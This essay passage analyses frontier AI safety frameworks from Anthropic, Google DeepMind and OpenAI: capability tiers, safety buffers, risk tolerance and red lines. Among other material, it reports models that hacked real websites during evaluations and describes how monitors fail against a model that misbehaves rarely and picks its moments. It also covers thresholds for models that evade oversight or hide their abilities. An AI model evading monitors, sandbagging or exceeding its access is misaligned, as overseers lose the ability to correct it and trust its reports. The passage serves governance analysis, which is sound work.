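Suppose a model can do everything a newly hired researcher does but speeds up the company's progress by only a third, because the company still has to wait for senior researchers' decisions and for computing power. That model would have crossed the lower threshold in January 2026 but no threshold in March.

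Anthropic previously had to write an "affirmative case" when it crossed the lower threshold, identifying the most pressing risks from a model that pursued goals its developers did not intend and explaining how the company had reduced them. Under version 3.0, Anthropic no longer commits to doing this, but recommends that developers across the industry make a "strong argument" about catastrophic risk once they reach the new threshold.

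The change came just as the lower threshold had become hard to apply. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic announced that its Claude Opus 4.6 model had not crossed the threshold, but that confidently ruling this out was getting harder and required more subjective judgment than the company liked. Anthropic dropped the test that made the work required by the threshold compulsory, but kept much of the work. It had already promised a sabotage risk report for every future model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, whether or not the model crossed the threshold. That promise counts against the obvious suspicion that Anthropic removed a threshold its next model would have crossed. The Risk Reports introduced in version 3.0 may also include some of the same analysis.

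Anthropic corrected the new threshold within six weeks, after readers pointed out that "two years in one" could mean either that AI capabilities improve twice as fast or that researchers become twice as productive. Version 3.1, of April 2026, specified the first meaning. That threshold is harder to meet if computing power limits progress, because researchers who work twice as fast may still have to wait for the same machines.

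### What Anthropic added in place of the upper levels

Anthropic now publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals for security, safeguards, alignment and policy over the coming months and years. One early goal was to start ambitious research projects on security, and by April 2026 the company had started them and replaced the goal with more detailed ones. The goals are not binding, but Williams and Freund think they make Anthropic's progress easier to judge than the old ASL-4 standards did, because they are concrete. One disadvantage is that roadmap goals, unlike levels, depend on a plan and a date, so they don't require Anthropic to move faster if a model becomes dangerous sooner than expected.

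Version 3.0 also contains a threshold that can require outside review instead of safeguards. Anthropic calls a model "highly capable" if it could automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields where fast progress could threaten international security. If Anthropic redacts much of its Risk Report on such a model, an independent reviewer must check the report, including whether the redactions change its conclusions. In version 3.2, from April 2026, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers.

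The thresholds have continued to change. In May 2026, version 3.3 revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons to match the feared scenario more closely. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists updates to this threshold and the one for AI research among the changes since the previous report.

### Google DeepMind added levels at the bottom

Google DeepMind (2024) began with seven Critical Capability Levels (CCLs) in four areas: autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine learning research. They included one for models that could help amateurs with biological weapons and another for models that could help experts. In versions 2.0 (February 2025) and 3.0 (September 2025), the company combined some levels and added others, such as one for harmful manipulation. Version 3.1, dated 17 April 2026, has five CCLs.

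With the same version, Google added two Tracked Capability Levels (TCLs). Google defines a CCL as a level at which a model without safeguards may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. A TCL is lower and concerns harm that is "significant but not severe." *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025), a post that Google updated on the day of the change, explained that the new levels would help the company spot and evaluate less extreme risks sooner. Version 3.1 was still the newest edition in late September 2026, according to *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (Rijo, 2026).

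Google already had an "alert threshold" slightly below each CCL, to warn that a model may reach the CCL before the next full assessment. When a model sets off an alert, Google investigates and prepares a response. If it finds the model still far from the CCL, it may move the alert threshold. A TCL instead marks a danger in its own right. When a model reaches one, Google has to judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable before a general release. Unlike at a CCL, it does not have to support that judgment with a safety case, which is a structured argument that the safeguards have reduced the risk enough.

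One TCL covers CBRN weapons and is worded much like the CCL above it, except that the expected harm is "significant" instead of "severe." *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis from the research organization GovAI, criticizes Google for not explaining how the two differ in practice. Evaluators may therefore struggle to classify a model that could help with an attack but not a mass-casualty one.

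The other TCL covers stealth and situational awareness. A model reaches it if it understands its own circumstances and can evade basic oversight well enough that Google cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control. The GovAI analysis calls this arguably the most important TCL to get right but finds its definition vague, with no indication of which tests would show whether a model has reached it.

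Google already had a trial CCL with almost the same definition as this level in 2025, called Instrumental Reasoning Level 1. It also had a Level 2, for models that could undermine control even while automated monitors read their written reasoning. Version 3.1 turns the first into a TCL and has no equivalent of the second. So Google added an earlier step for CBRN weapons, but for misalignment it mostly reclassified an existing step and removed the one above it.

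### Which levels survived

AI companies kept low levels that required someone to act and dropped those that didn't, such as OpenAI's Low and Medium and Anthropic's ASL-1. Google's TCLs are at a similar point on the scale, but they come with an assessment and, if necessary, safeguards. OpenAI's Tier 1 is an exception because it adds no duty, but regulators can use it to see where OpenAI thinks a model stands.

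All three companies had trouble specifying safeguards for models they had not yet built, and each handled it differently. OpenAI kept the Critical level but left its safeguards blank, defaulting to a halt until it had written them. Anthropic removed its blank level. Google kept its upper thresholds but reserved the right to choose the specific measures when a model reaches them, because it cannot always anticipate which will be appropriate. All five CCLs in Google's current framework are labeled "level 1," although none has a level 2.

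Google recommends a level of security for each CCL, using a five-level scale from the RAND Corporation, a research institute. The scale ranks protections by how capable a thief they could stop. Google recommends level 4 for a model that can automate the work of any of its AI research teams, but adds that the whole industry would have to adopt this standard. Anthropic gave a similar reason for moving the same level of security into its recommendations. Securing the most dangerous models is therefore difficult partly because companies don't know exactly what protection is needed, and partly because a company that roughly knows may still be unwilling to pay for it alone.

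Companies can also change what a level requires without changing how many there are. In May 2025, with version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 Security Standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. The previous text had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working under a state's control. In April 2026, Google raised the recommended security for its weapons, cyberattack and manipulation CCLs from RAND's level 2 to its own "level 2+", which adds protection against insiders and well-resourced criminals.

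The companies have diverged most over AI that does AI research. Anthropic has one threshold for it, while OpenAI and Google each have two. A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold if, compared with 2024, it helps as much as giving every researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. Google's lower threshold requires AI progress to have accelerated "substantially" from historical rates, but Google doesn't give a number.

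OpenAI's Critical threshold requires either an AI agent that outperforms human research scientists or a generation of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. A company whose rate of progress had tripled would be well past Anthropic's only threshold, which requires a doubling, but would not yet meet OpenAI's speed test for Critical.

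## How many tiers should a ladder have?

Adding a level lets a developer match safeguards more closely to a model's danger. It also adds a boundary, and each boundary needs a definition, a test and a decision about models close to it. The right number of levels therefore depends largely on how accurately evaluators can measure danger, and on how much worse it is to apply too few safeguards than too many.

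### An invented example

This example uses invented numbers. Suppose every model has a true danger score, and these scores are spread evenly between 0 and 100. Evaluators can only estimate the scores with a test. The test's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5, so about two in three results fall within 5 points of the true score.

With two levels and a boundary at 50, evaluators will almost never misplace a model whose true score is 80, because the test would have to be wrong by 30 points. They will put a model whose true score is 52 in the lower level about one time in three. Averaged over the whole scale, they will misplace about 4 percent of models, half too high and half too low. Each additional boundary raises that share by about 4 percentage points, as long as the levels stay much wider than the test error.

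| Levels | Boundaries | Models in the wrong level | Width of each level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 4% | 50 points |
| 4 | 3 | 12% | 25 points |
| 6 | 5 | 20% | 17 points |

The wider a level is, the more poorly its safeguards may fit the danger of a particular model in it. On the two-level ladder, models at 51 and 99 get the same safeguards. Safeguards designed for the model at 99 place a heavy and mostly unnecessary burden on the model at 51, while safeguards designed for the model at 51 leave the model at 99 badly underprotected.

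The error rates make extra levels look worse than they are, because nearly all the misplaced models are borderline, with true scores on average only about 3 points from the boundary. If the developer designs each level's safeguards for the most dangerous model in it, a model placed one level too low gets safeguards about 3 points too weak, however many levels there are. Going from two levels to four cuts the average excess protection from 25 points to about 13. Four levels are therefore better than two unless a missing point of protection does more than about a hundred times as much harm as a surplus point. For going from four levels to six, that threshold is only about thirty times.

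This comparison assumes that danger rises smoothly. If it jumps at a boundary, for instance because models above that boundary can complete the last step in making a weapon, a model just above it needs far more protection than one just below. The simple count of errors is then a better guide.

Real test errors may also be biased in one direction. In October 2024, Anthropic reported that some of its evaluations lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason in writing or taking the best of several attempts. Leaving these out makes a model look less capable than it is, although Anthropic thought a large underestimate unlikely. If the invented test scored models 5 points too low on top of its random error, about 5 percent of models would fall too low at each boundary, instead of 2 percent.

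### Boundaries that people can argue about

Two people can also classify the same model differently even when they agree on all the evidence. *Warnings based on risk matrices* (Taggart and Wilke, 2025) describes this problem in weather warnings, where two forecasters with identical estimates of a storm can issue different warning levels if the categories are poorly defined.

Disagreements about which tier a case belongs in are harder to settle when money is at stake. Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, gives an example from car safety, where engineers rate how often drivers meet a hazardous situation. One rating covers situations that most drivers meet a few times a year, and the next covers those that an average driver meets at least once a month. A situation that arises six times a year doesn't clearly fit either rating. Yet choosing the lower rating in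 a borderline case can move a component from safety class D to class C, which halves the development effort. Smaller steps between tiers would give people less reason to argue over each boundary, but would also create more boundaries.

Anthropic found its own levels far more ambiguous than it had expected. For example, the biology tests could not establish whether its models were dangerous. Anthropic applied the stronger safeguards as a precaution in such cases, but the uncertainty left it with only a weak case for asking the rest of the industry to act.

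Adding categories can hide danger by splitting its probability among them. Taggart and Wilke compare two forecasts under a rule that requires a warning when any category of rain reaches a 10 percent chance. The first forecast gives a 9 percent chance each of moderate, severe and extreme rain. The second gives an 11 percent chance of moderate rain and no chance of anything worse. Only the second leads to a warning, although the first gives a 27 percent chance of at least moderate rain. They propose defining each category as "this severe or worse". AI developers can do the same by asking at each level whether a model is at least that dangerous.

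### Why two categories can be too few

Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, examined the colored grids that many organizations use to rank hazards by likelihood and severity. He started from a modest requirement, that every hazard in the top category should carry more risk than any hazard in the bottom one. Eight to Late's blog post *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) works through the proof that a grid needs at least three colors to meet this requirement, where risk is likelihood multiplied by severity.

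A two-by-two grid of likelihood and severity shows why. Each axis is divided at the halfway point, and a hazard is red if it is in the upper half on both and green otherwise. A hazard with a 51 percent likelihood and a severity of 51 out of 100 is red, with a risk (likelihood times severity) of about 26. One with a 49 percent likelihood and the maximum severity is green, with a risk of 49. If the two mixed cells become yellow, every red hazard is at least as risky as every green one, but the yellow hazard with a risk of 49 still ranks below the red one with a risk of 26.

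Cox found that typical grids could correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, in some cases less than 10 percent. When more likely hazards tend to be less severe, a grid can do worse than random choice. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices*, the risk within a single cell can vary by a factor of 100 if each band on both axes spans a factor of ten.

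The theorem's minimum of three levels does not apply to most AI safety frameworks, because they rank models on capability alone. On a single scale, two levels are enough to ensure that every model in the upper level ranks above every model in the lower one. The theorem is more relevant to developers that combine several factors into one score, as NVIDIA does.

Another of Cox's conditions applies better to safety ladders. He required that a small change in a hazard should not move it straight from the lowest category to the highest. On a two-level ladder, every move up does this. The jump matters little if the upper level only adds a filter, but if the upper level stops development, a developer has good reason to add a level in between.

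### When fewer grades inform the public better

The number of levels also affects what people outside the company learn, and fewer levels can be better even if the tests are perfect. *Coarse Grades* (Harbaugh and Rasmusen, 2018) asks why certifiers often measure a product exactly and then publish only "pass". In its model, each firm knows its product's quality and can pay a fixed cost to have it certified. Buyers assume that an uncertified product has the average quality of all uncertified products. The certifier wants buyers' estimates of quality to be as accurate as possible.

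In the simplest case, quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and certification costs 0.4. If the certifier publishes exact scores, only firms above 0.8 apply. A firm at exactly 0.8 would have 0.4 left after paying for certification, the same as it would get without it, because uncertified products average 0.4. Buyers therefore learn little about the bottom four-fifths of the market.

If the certifier instead publishes only whether a product is above 0.5, the passing products average 0.75 and the rest 0.25. A pass is worth 0.5 to a firm, more than it costs, so every firm above 0.5 applies. The average squared error in buyers' estimates falls by half, from about 0.043 to 0.021. An "honors" scheme, which gives a plain pass between 0.4 and 0.8 and exact scores above that, reduces the error to about 0.011.

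Harbaugh and Rasmusen prove that exact grading is never the most informative scheme in their model. The best scheme is either pass-fail or honors, unless buyers expect different quality from different firms, in which case several letter grades can be best. Environmental labels fit the theory. Of 174 voluntary labels in OECD countries, only five had exact scores or more than a few grades, while all five mandatory labels did.

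The result depends on firms being free to refuse testing. It could apply to an AI developer that would agree to outside testing if the published verdict were only "below High", but not if an exact score showed that its model had barely qualified. It gives no reason for coarse grades where the law requires testing. The theoretical model also assumes perfect measurement and fixed quality, so it leaves out errors near the boundary between grades and any effect of grades on a developer's effort. The result applies only to published grades, so a developer could publish two levels while using detailed scores internally and giving them to a regulator.

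### How safety buffers use up the scale

Evaluators can reduce the most dangerous errors with a safety buffer, which makes a test trigger before a model reaches the real threshold. In the invented example with two levels, about 2 percent of all models are really above 50 but score below it. If the stronger safeguards apply from a score of 45, only about 0.4 percent of all models need them but don't get them, and from 40 only about 0.04 percent. But the share of models that get the stronger safeguards without needing them rises from 2 percent to about 5 percent with the smaller buffer and 10 percent with the larger one.

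Buffers take up more of the scale as a ladder gains levels. A 10-point buffer covers a fifth of a 50-point level but three-fifths of a 17-point one. On a six-level ladder with buffers of this size, about half of all models would have the safeguards of the level above their own. The developer would have to maintain six levels but would lose much of the close fit between models and safeguards that the extra levels were meant to provide.

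Caputo, Campos and colleagues (2025) wrote *Risk Tiers* after the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative held a meeting of experts from government, industry, academia and civil society. They recommend matching each buffer to the likely measurement error, with larger buffers at higher tiers. They would also require stronger evidence from anyone who wanted to shrink a buffer. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks*, similarly argues for a larger buffer than the one in Anthropic's first policy.

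Such advice is hard to follow if a developer cannot measure its buffer. In October 2024, Anthropic admitted that one set of its tests was not designed to establish the sixfold buffer it had promised. It said it had relied on observation and rough predictions instead. It considered the risk minimal while capabilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale, but said it might need quantitative predictions later. In the same update, it extended the interval between tests from three months to six to avoid rushed work. A longer interval requires a larger buffer because a model has more time to improve between tests, and Anthropic could not reliably measure the buffer it had.

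Evaluators who cannot work out how large a buffer should be can still state how confident they are in a classification. *A review of qualitative risk assessment in animal health* describes a British scheme for non-native species in which assessors rate their confidence from "low" (about a 35 percent chance or less of being right) to "very high" (about 90 percent or better). If AI evaluators did the same, a regulator would know which models were borderline without needing an extra tier for them.

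### Counting responses and setting cutoffs

*Risk matrices* (2010), an article in a health and safety journal, bases the number of categories on the number of different actions an organization needs to take. An employer that wants a category in which work must stop needs a boundary for it. The same rule sets an upper limit on the number of tiers for AI developers. If a company can specify only one set of stronger safeguards, the only further requirement it could add at a second level is a halt.

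Krisper would replace categories with numerical estimates of risk. Even then, someone has to decide how large a loss is tolerable at each probability, so at least one boundary remains. Anthropic moved partway toward this approach when it introduced Risk Reports. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, has a full section on these reports and puts its notes on the AI Safety Levels in an appendix.

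Caputo and colleagues think the number of tiers and their cutoffs should depend on society's risk tolerance and on the sources of each risk. They sketch four tiers, from "acceptable" to "unacceptable", and give the example of a society that accepts a 1 percent chance of serious harm but not a 5 percent chance. Tolerance can also affect the number of tiers. In the invented ladder, for example, people who consider missing protection a thousand times worse than surplus protection would choose two wide levels over four narrow ones, and accept that many models would carry safeguards they did not need. Caputo and colleagues think governments and the public should make this choice, not companies. They suggest surveys as a start, but leave open how to find out what people will tolerate.

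They also expect the method to differ between dangers. In cybersecurity, minor attacks will probably come before major ones, and existing reporting systems will record many of them, so developers can check their estimates and set numerical cutoffs. For dangers that nobody can yet quantify, they suggest tiers based on scenarios, with the full disaster as the top tier and partial versions of it below. A company could therefore reasonably have more levels for cyberattack than for loss of control, because it would have far fewer loss-of-control incidents to show whether neighboring levels differed.

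## How much risk does a ladder accept at each level?

A ladder allows some risk at every level where work may continue. If it lets a developer release a model after adding certain safeguards, whoever wrote that rule has accepted the remaining risk, even if nobody has estimated it. The public has to live with that risk whether the developer regrets it or thinks the model's benefits outweigh it.

Residual risk is the risk without safeguards multiplied by the share that the safeguards fail to stop. If a model without safeguards would have a 2 percent chance of causing a disaster, and its safeguards stop nine-tenths of that risk, the residual risk is 0.2 percent. Risk tolerance is the highest residual risk that a developer or a society is willing to accept.

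### Holding risk steady on the way up

The following example uses invented numbers. Without safeguards, a model's chance of causing a particular disaster each year is 0.1 percent at the first level of a three-level ladder, 2 percent at the second and 20 percent at the third. The developer accepts at most a 0.01 percent chance a year, or one in 10,000, at every level.

| Level | Yearly risk without safeguards | Share the safeguards must stop | Failures allowed | Test attacks needed without a failure |
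|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 90% | 1 in 10 | About 30 |
| 2 | 2% | 99.5% | 1 in 200 | About 600 |
| 3 | 20% | 99.95% | 1 in 2,000 | About 6,000 |

The last column shows how many realistic, independent attacks in a row the safeguards would have to withstand before the developer could be 95 percent confident of meeting the limit. It therefore becomes harder to prove that the safeguards are good enough, as well as to build them.

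Suppose the developer reaches the third level with safeguards that still stop 99.5 percent of the risk. The residual risk is then 0.1 percent, ten times the tolerance. A rule that only required stronger safeguards at each level would barely help, because the developer could comply by going from 99.5 to 99.6 percent, which would leave a residual risk of 0.08 percent.

The total also depends on how many developers there are. If five companies each run a separate 0.01 percent annual risk, the chance that at least one causes the disaster is about 0.05 percent a year, or one in 2,000. If all five are at the third level with safeguards stuck at 99.5 percent, the chance is about 0.5 percent a year and nearly 5 percent over a decade. Caputo and colleagues point out that most discussion of AI risk management is about one company at a time, while society accepts the risk from all of them together.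 Even if every company kept to its own limit, the total would rise whenever a new one joined.

### What developers have promised

OpenAI promises to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before it releases a High model. In May, before it began the rewrite, OpenAI (2026) still described the Preparedness Framework, which contains this promise, as the foundation of its approach. Under the framework, staff choose how to measure how well each safeguard works and what score it must reach, then write a report that includes an assessment of the residual risk. The Safety Advisory Group uses this report to advise OpenAI's leadership, which makes the final decision.

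The framework gives no figure for how small the residual risk must be. Its standard for misuse safeguards at High requires them to "sufficiently minimize" the risk, which repeats the goal without defining it. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, objects that the level of assurance required is very unclear. A strict panel and a lenient one could both follow the text and accept risks that differed by a factor of ten.

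Until February 2026, Anthropic promised to keep risks below "acceptable levels", also without giving a number. The "strong argument" that it now recommends to the whole industry must show, according to Williams and Freund, that catastrophic harm will not become significantly more likely. The developer therefore has to prove that the risk will not increase significantly, rather than that the total risk is acceptable, which can be done even if the risk was already far too high.

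xAI's limit of one answer in twenty restricted questions is a number, but it measures how a model behaves on a test, and nobody knows how it translates into a chance of disaster. If the share of questions answered were also the share of risk left over, xAI's limit would be good enough for the first level of the invented ladder and ten times too loose for the second. The European Union's code of practice requires developers to set criteria for accepting risk, but lets them choose the criteria.

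### Risk compared with rivals

A developer can also avoid stating a tolerance by measuring its marginal risk, which is the risk its model adds to what rivals already cause. OpenAI's 2025 framework allows the company to lower its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable protection. OpenAI must first confirm rigorously that this has happened. It must also judge that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported that safety and security experts were divided over the framework.

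Anthropic's version of this clause grew broader over time. In 2023, the company reserved the right to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. From the second version of the policy, it could also loosen them if a competitor had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then also argue to the US government for regulation. Under version 3.0, the company instead starts with a lower level of protection and goes further if others do or if it has a clear lead. It also promises to make a significant effort to match any competitor's more effective safeguards if the cost is comparable.

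Marginal risk is a sensible measure when the models are substitutes. A terrorist who can already get a recipe from one company's unprotected model gains little from a second model, so a company that withheld its own would give up the benefits without preventing much harm. Even then, the second model may be easier to use or may correct an error in the first one's recipe.

The reasoning fails when each model is a separate source of danger. A model that might sabotage its own developer does not become safer because a rival's model might do the same, and the two risks add up. Marginal comparisons can also let total risk grow gradually. Suppose ten successive releases each increase overall risk by 10%, and each developer compares its model only with the risk level after the previous release. Overall risk ends up about 2.6 times as high. OpenAI's requirement that overall risk not meaningfully increase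 would prevent this only if the company kept measuring from the same starting point.

Partly for this reason, Anthropic reports both marginal risk and what it calls absolute risk, the level the world would face if every developer had models and practices like Anthropic's. In the invented example, absolute risk is the 0.05 percent from five companies, not the 0.01 percent from one. If Anthropic relies partly on marginal risk to justify going ahead, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report. Williams and Freund worry that any such clause gives a company that wants to proceed a reason to argue that its own contribution is small.

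### The risk that Anthropic declares

Anthropic's Risk Reports come closest to a published statement of residual risk. In a pilot report, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) assessed the risk that Anthropic's models would act on their own in ways that later contributed to a catastrophe, and called it very low but not fully negligible. The company published its first full report in February 2026 and its second, which covers the period up to 15 July, on 14 August.

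| Danger | February 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned or sabotaging models | Very low but not negligible | Low |
| Automated research | Very low | Low |
| Chemical and biological weapons | Very low but not negligible for known weapons; low, with substantial uncertainty, for novel ones | Low but not negligible |

Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic raised the misalignment rating because of recent cybersecurity incidents. The company did not broadly slow development in response, though it had no plan to release Model 2, its strongest system. So it tolerated at least a "low" risk. Its upper limit is less clear. Williams and Freund note that under the current policy Anthropic could declare the industry's risk unacceptably high and still proceed.

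For misalignment, Anthropic uses nearly the same formula as the invented example. It multiplies the probability that a problem occurs, the harm it would cause, and the fraction of that harm that safeguards would fail to prevent. It does this separately for known problems, unknown problems that would affect a model's behavior broadly, and unknown problems that would appear only in particular situations. But Anthropic describes these factors in words rather than numbers. It considers severe, broad and unknown misalignment "very unlikely", and the resulting harm only "somewhat likely to be mitigated". Because "somewhat likely" is far below 99.95 percent, the low rating for this kind of misalignment depends mostly on its being rare.

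The report also includes figures on how well Anthropic monitors its staff's use of its models, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz goes through in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). A second round of filtering cuts false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two cases it also discarded most of the real problems. One monitor checks only a quarter of the potentially important actions taken through common coding tools. In a separate failure, models had unintended internet access in about 141,000 evaluation runs and hacked real websites three times. Anthropic noticed only when events at OpenAI prompted it to look back. Monitoring is one layer among several, and it would probably catch a model that misbehaved often, but it is much weaker evidence against a model that misbehaved rarely and chose when to do so.

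A safeguard can also be switched off without anyone noticing. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that filters meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on certain contractors' conversations, involving about 50,000 people, from May 2025 to April 2026. Anthropic published its February rating of "very low" during this period and revised it to "low" in August. A contractor is unlikely to have used the gap to make a weapon, but the episode suggests that other gaps may exist, and an estimate based on how well filters perform in tests would miss them.

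METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, concluded in May that the February report did not adequately support its "very low" rating for automated research. For the August report, METR received a private version and extensive internal data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk was low but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's threshold for automated research. These findings are compatible because Anthropic treats that threshold, a doubling in the pace of AI progress, as an early warning. It is most concerned about an acceleration of a thousandfold or more within a year. Crossing the threshold therefore means that danger may be approaching, but it doesn't show how much danger Anthropic would accept.

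The check on the misalignment rating was lighter. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but removed nothing from it.

Anthropic does give numbers for novel biological weapons. According to Mowshowitz, it puts the chance that a particular well-resourced group attempts to develop one at 1 to 10 percent, the chance that an attempt succeeds at 1 to 10 percent, and the chance that someone then uses the weapon, deliberately or by accident, at 5 to 20 percent per decade. Multiplying these gives a chance of between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500 for each group. The overall estimates Anthropic discusses range from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade, which is what ten such groups would produce.

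The top of that range is about 0.2 percent a year. Anthropic thinks such a weapon could do at least ten times as much damage as COVID-19, and notes that a 1 percent yearly chance of another COVID-19 could mean hundreds of billions of dollars in expected damage. By the same reckoning, the expected damage at the top of the range is at least twice as high. These are the odds of the catastrophe happening from any cause, so they do not contradict a low rating for Anthropic's models, but they show that a small probability can be a large risk. Mowshowitz also complains that "very low", "low" and "medium" lack strict definitions, and he leans toward "medium" for misalignment.

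### Choosing the tolerance first

*Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) argues that developers should decide how much risk is too much before they decide which capabilities are too dangerous. A risk threshold might state that a model must not raise the probability of a certain amount of economic damage by more than a certain number of percentage points. Developers would use it to set their capability thresholds, then rely mainly on those in everyday decisions, because capabilities are much easier to test than risk.

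If the tolerance in the invented ladder is 0.01 percent and the best available safeguards stop 99.5 percent of the risk, the developer can accept a model whose risk without safeguards is at most 2 percent. Evaluators would work out which capabilities correspond to 2 percent and set the threshold there. A model beyond it would have to wait for better safeguards. Without a stated tolerance, the developer could set the threshold almost anywhere, and nobody outside the company could show that the choice was wrong.

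In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer make a harsher criticism. They are researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction. They examined five frameworks dating from December 2023 to March 2025. None stated how much residual risk the company would accept or described a process for estimating that risk. The researchers want companies to have a method for producing these numbers that includes the chance that evaluators fail to anticipate or detect a dangerous ability. They do not insist that the framework itself contain the numbers, which may change often.

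Leaving out those chances can make the rest of the calculation almost irrelevant. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that a model at the third level of the invented ladder has another equally dangerous ability that nobody tested for and no safeguard covers. That chance alone adds 0.2 percentage points to the annual risk, twenty times the tolerance, and improving the existing filters would not reduce it.

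In its 2025 policy, Anthropic promised a compelling case that no threat it had left unevaluated carried substantial risk, but it left highly persuasive models out of its commitments because it did not yet understand them well enough. Collman and colleagues argue that an estimate putting the risk from persuasion below some small percentage would have justified the omission, but that a lack of understanding does not. Anthropic's first full Risk Report, which appeared after they wrote, partly addresses this criticism by assessing the company's activities as a whole. The August report also lists ways in which its own argument could fail, such as models hiding abilities better than Anthropic believes, though most of its conclusions are still expressed in words rather than numbers.

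The main reply is that nobody can yet estimate these probabilities well enough to use them. Caputo and colleagues think the margins of error are unacceptably large for some dangers, and Anthropic's estimates for novel biological weapons support this view. The highest estimate is 400 times the lowest, while the risk at the top of the invented ladder is only 200 times the risk at the bottom, so a developer with estimates this imprecise could not tell which level a model belonged to.

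Collman and colleagues would still publish the guess so that others could criticize it. They cite NASA as an organization that publishes both its estimates of the risk of catastrophic failure and the level at which it would halt. An estimate with a wide range can still settle some cases, because a developer should stop if even the lowest plausible figure is above its tolerance. More importantly, the reply explains only why developers lack good estimates of risk. A tolerance is a decision about how much risk to accept, and a company can make it before knowing how dangerous its models are.

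### A ladder with published limits

Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) published *The Tolerability of Risk from Nuclear Power Stations* in 1988, after a long public inquiry into the proposed Sizewell B reactor. The document divides risks into three regions. A risk in the top region is unacceptable whatever the benefits, except in extraordinary circumstances. A risk in the middle is tolerable if the operator has reduced it as far as is reasonably practicable. A risk at the bottom is broadly acceptable, and HSE does not usually require further action to reduce it. HSE later extended the approach to other industries in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001).

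HSE defined the boundaries by yearly risk of death. A risk above about 1 in 1,000 is unacceptable for a worker, and the limit is 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public who has not chosen the risk. Below about 1 in a million, the risk is broadly acceptable for both. HSE based the limit for workers on the risks people already ran in the most dangerous ordinary jobs, so it could choose that limit without knowing how safe reactors were. For a single industrial site, it proposed that an accident killing 50 or more people should be no more likely than 1 in 5,000 a year.

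HSE calls a risk "tolerable" if society will put up with it for the sake of the benefits, as long as the operator keeps it under control and continues to look for ways to reduce it. The term does not imply that HSE is content with the risk. The operator must take any further precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the improvement in safety. In the invented ladder, a developer that reached 99.95 percent would have met its target and could stop there. Under the British rule, it would also have to add a cheap filter that stopped half of what remained. It also could not excuse a risk above the upper limit by pointing to a more dangerous competitor.

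The scheme would be harder to apply to AI, because developers don't have the long record of safeguard failures that engineers have for pumps and valves. It also doesn't automatically solve the problem of adding up risks, since the limit for large accidents applies to one site at a time. A regulator could instead set a limit for the whole industry and divide it among the developers. With a limit of 1 in 5,000 a year and five developers, each could run a risk of 0.004 percent a year. Safeguards at the third level of the invented ladder would then have to stop 99.98 percent of the risk. Even that limit is for a disaster with 50 deaths, far fewer than the thousands that OpenAI's framework is meant to prevent.

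## What is the case for a single red line?

The main argument for a red line is that it makes coordination easier. Rivals who distrust each other may be able to agree on a simple prohibition even if they could never agree on a schedule of tolerable risks, and the prohibition may then be harder to weaken gradually. A "single" red line means one limit for each danger, with no steps below it. Most proposals list several such limits.

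### Why "no gas" is easier to keep than "some gas"

The armies that fought in Europe in the Second World War had large stocks of poison gas but did not use it on the battlefield, although Japan used gas in China. A treaty had banned the use of gas in 1925. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, the economist Thomas Schelling (1980) nevertheless considered the wartime agreement largely tacit, with each side guessing what the other would accept.

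A rule allowing gas only against soldiers, only in defense or only after a warning might have made sense. But an enemy who met gas on the battlefield would have had to work out which rule the other side thought it was following, and whether it would still follow that rule the next week. A rule of "no gas" avoids these questions. Schelling concluded that rivals who cannot negotiate fully need limits that differ from the alternatives in kind, not only in degree.

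Schelling illustrated this with a thought experiment in which several people each write down a limit on the use of nuclear weapons, without consulting one another, and win a prize only if all the limits match. They may choose any rule about size, targets, frequency or warning. He predicted that people who picked a particular size would match few others or none, while simple limits, such as no use at all, could lead people to the same answer.

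A difference in kind also protects a limit from gradual erosion. Suppose two AI developers agree on a maximum amount of computing power for training a model, and one exceeds it by 5 percent. The other may prefer to raise the limit by 5 percent than to lose the agreement, but the new limit is no better a place to stop than the old one. Fifteen such increases would double the limit. The first use of gas, by contrast, clearly ends the agreement. Both sides know they may not find another limit in time, and fear of that outcome helps deter them from crossing the line.

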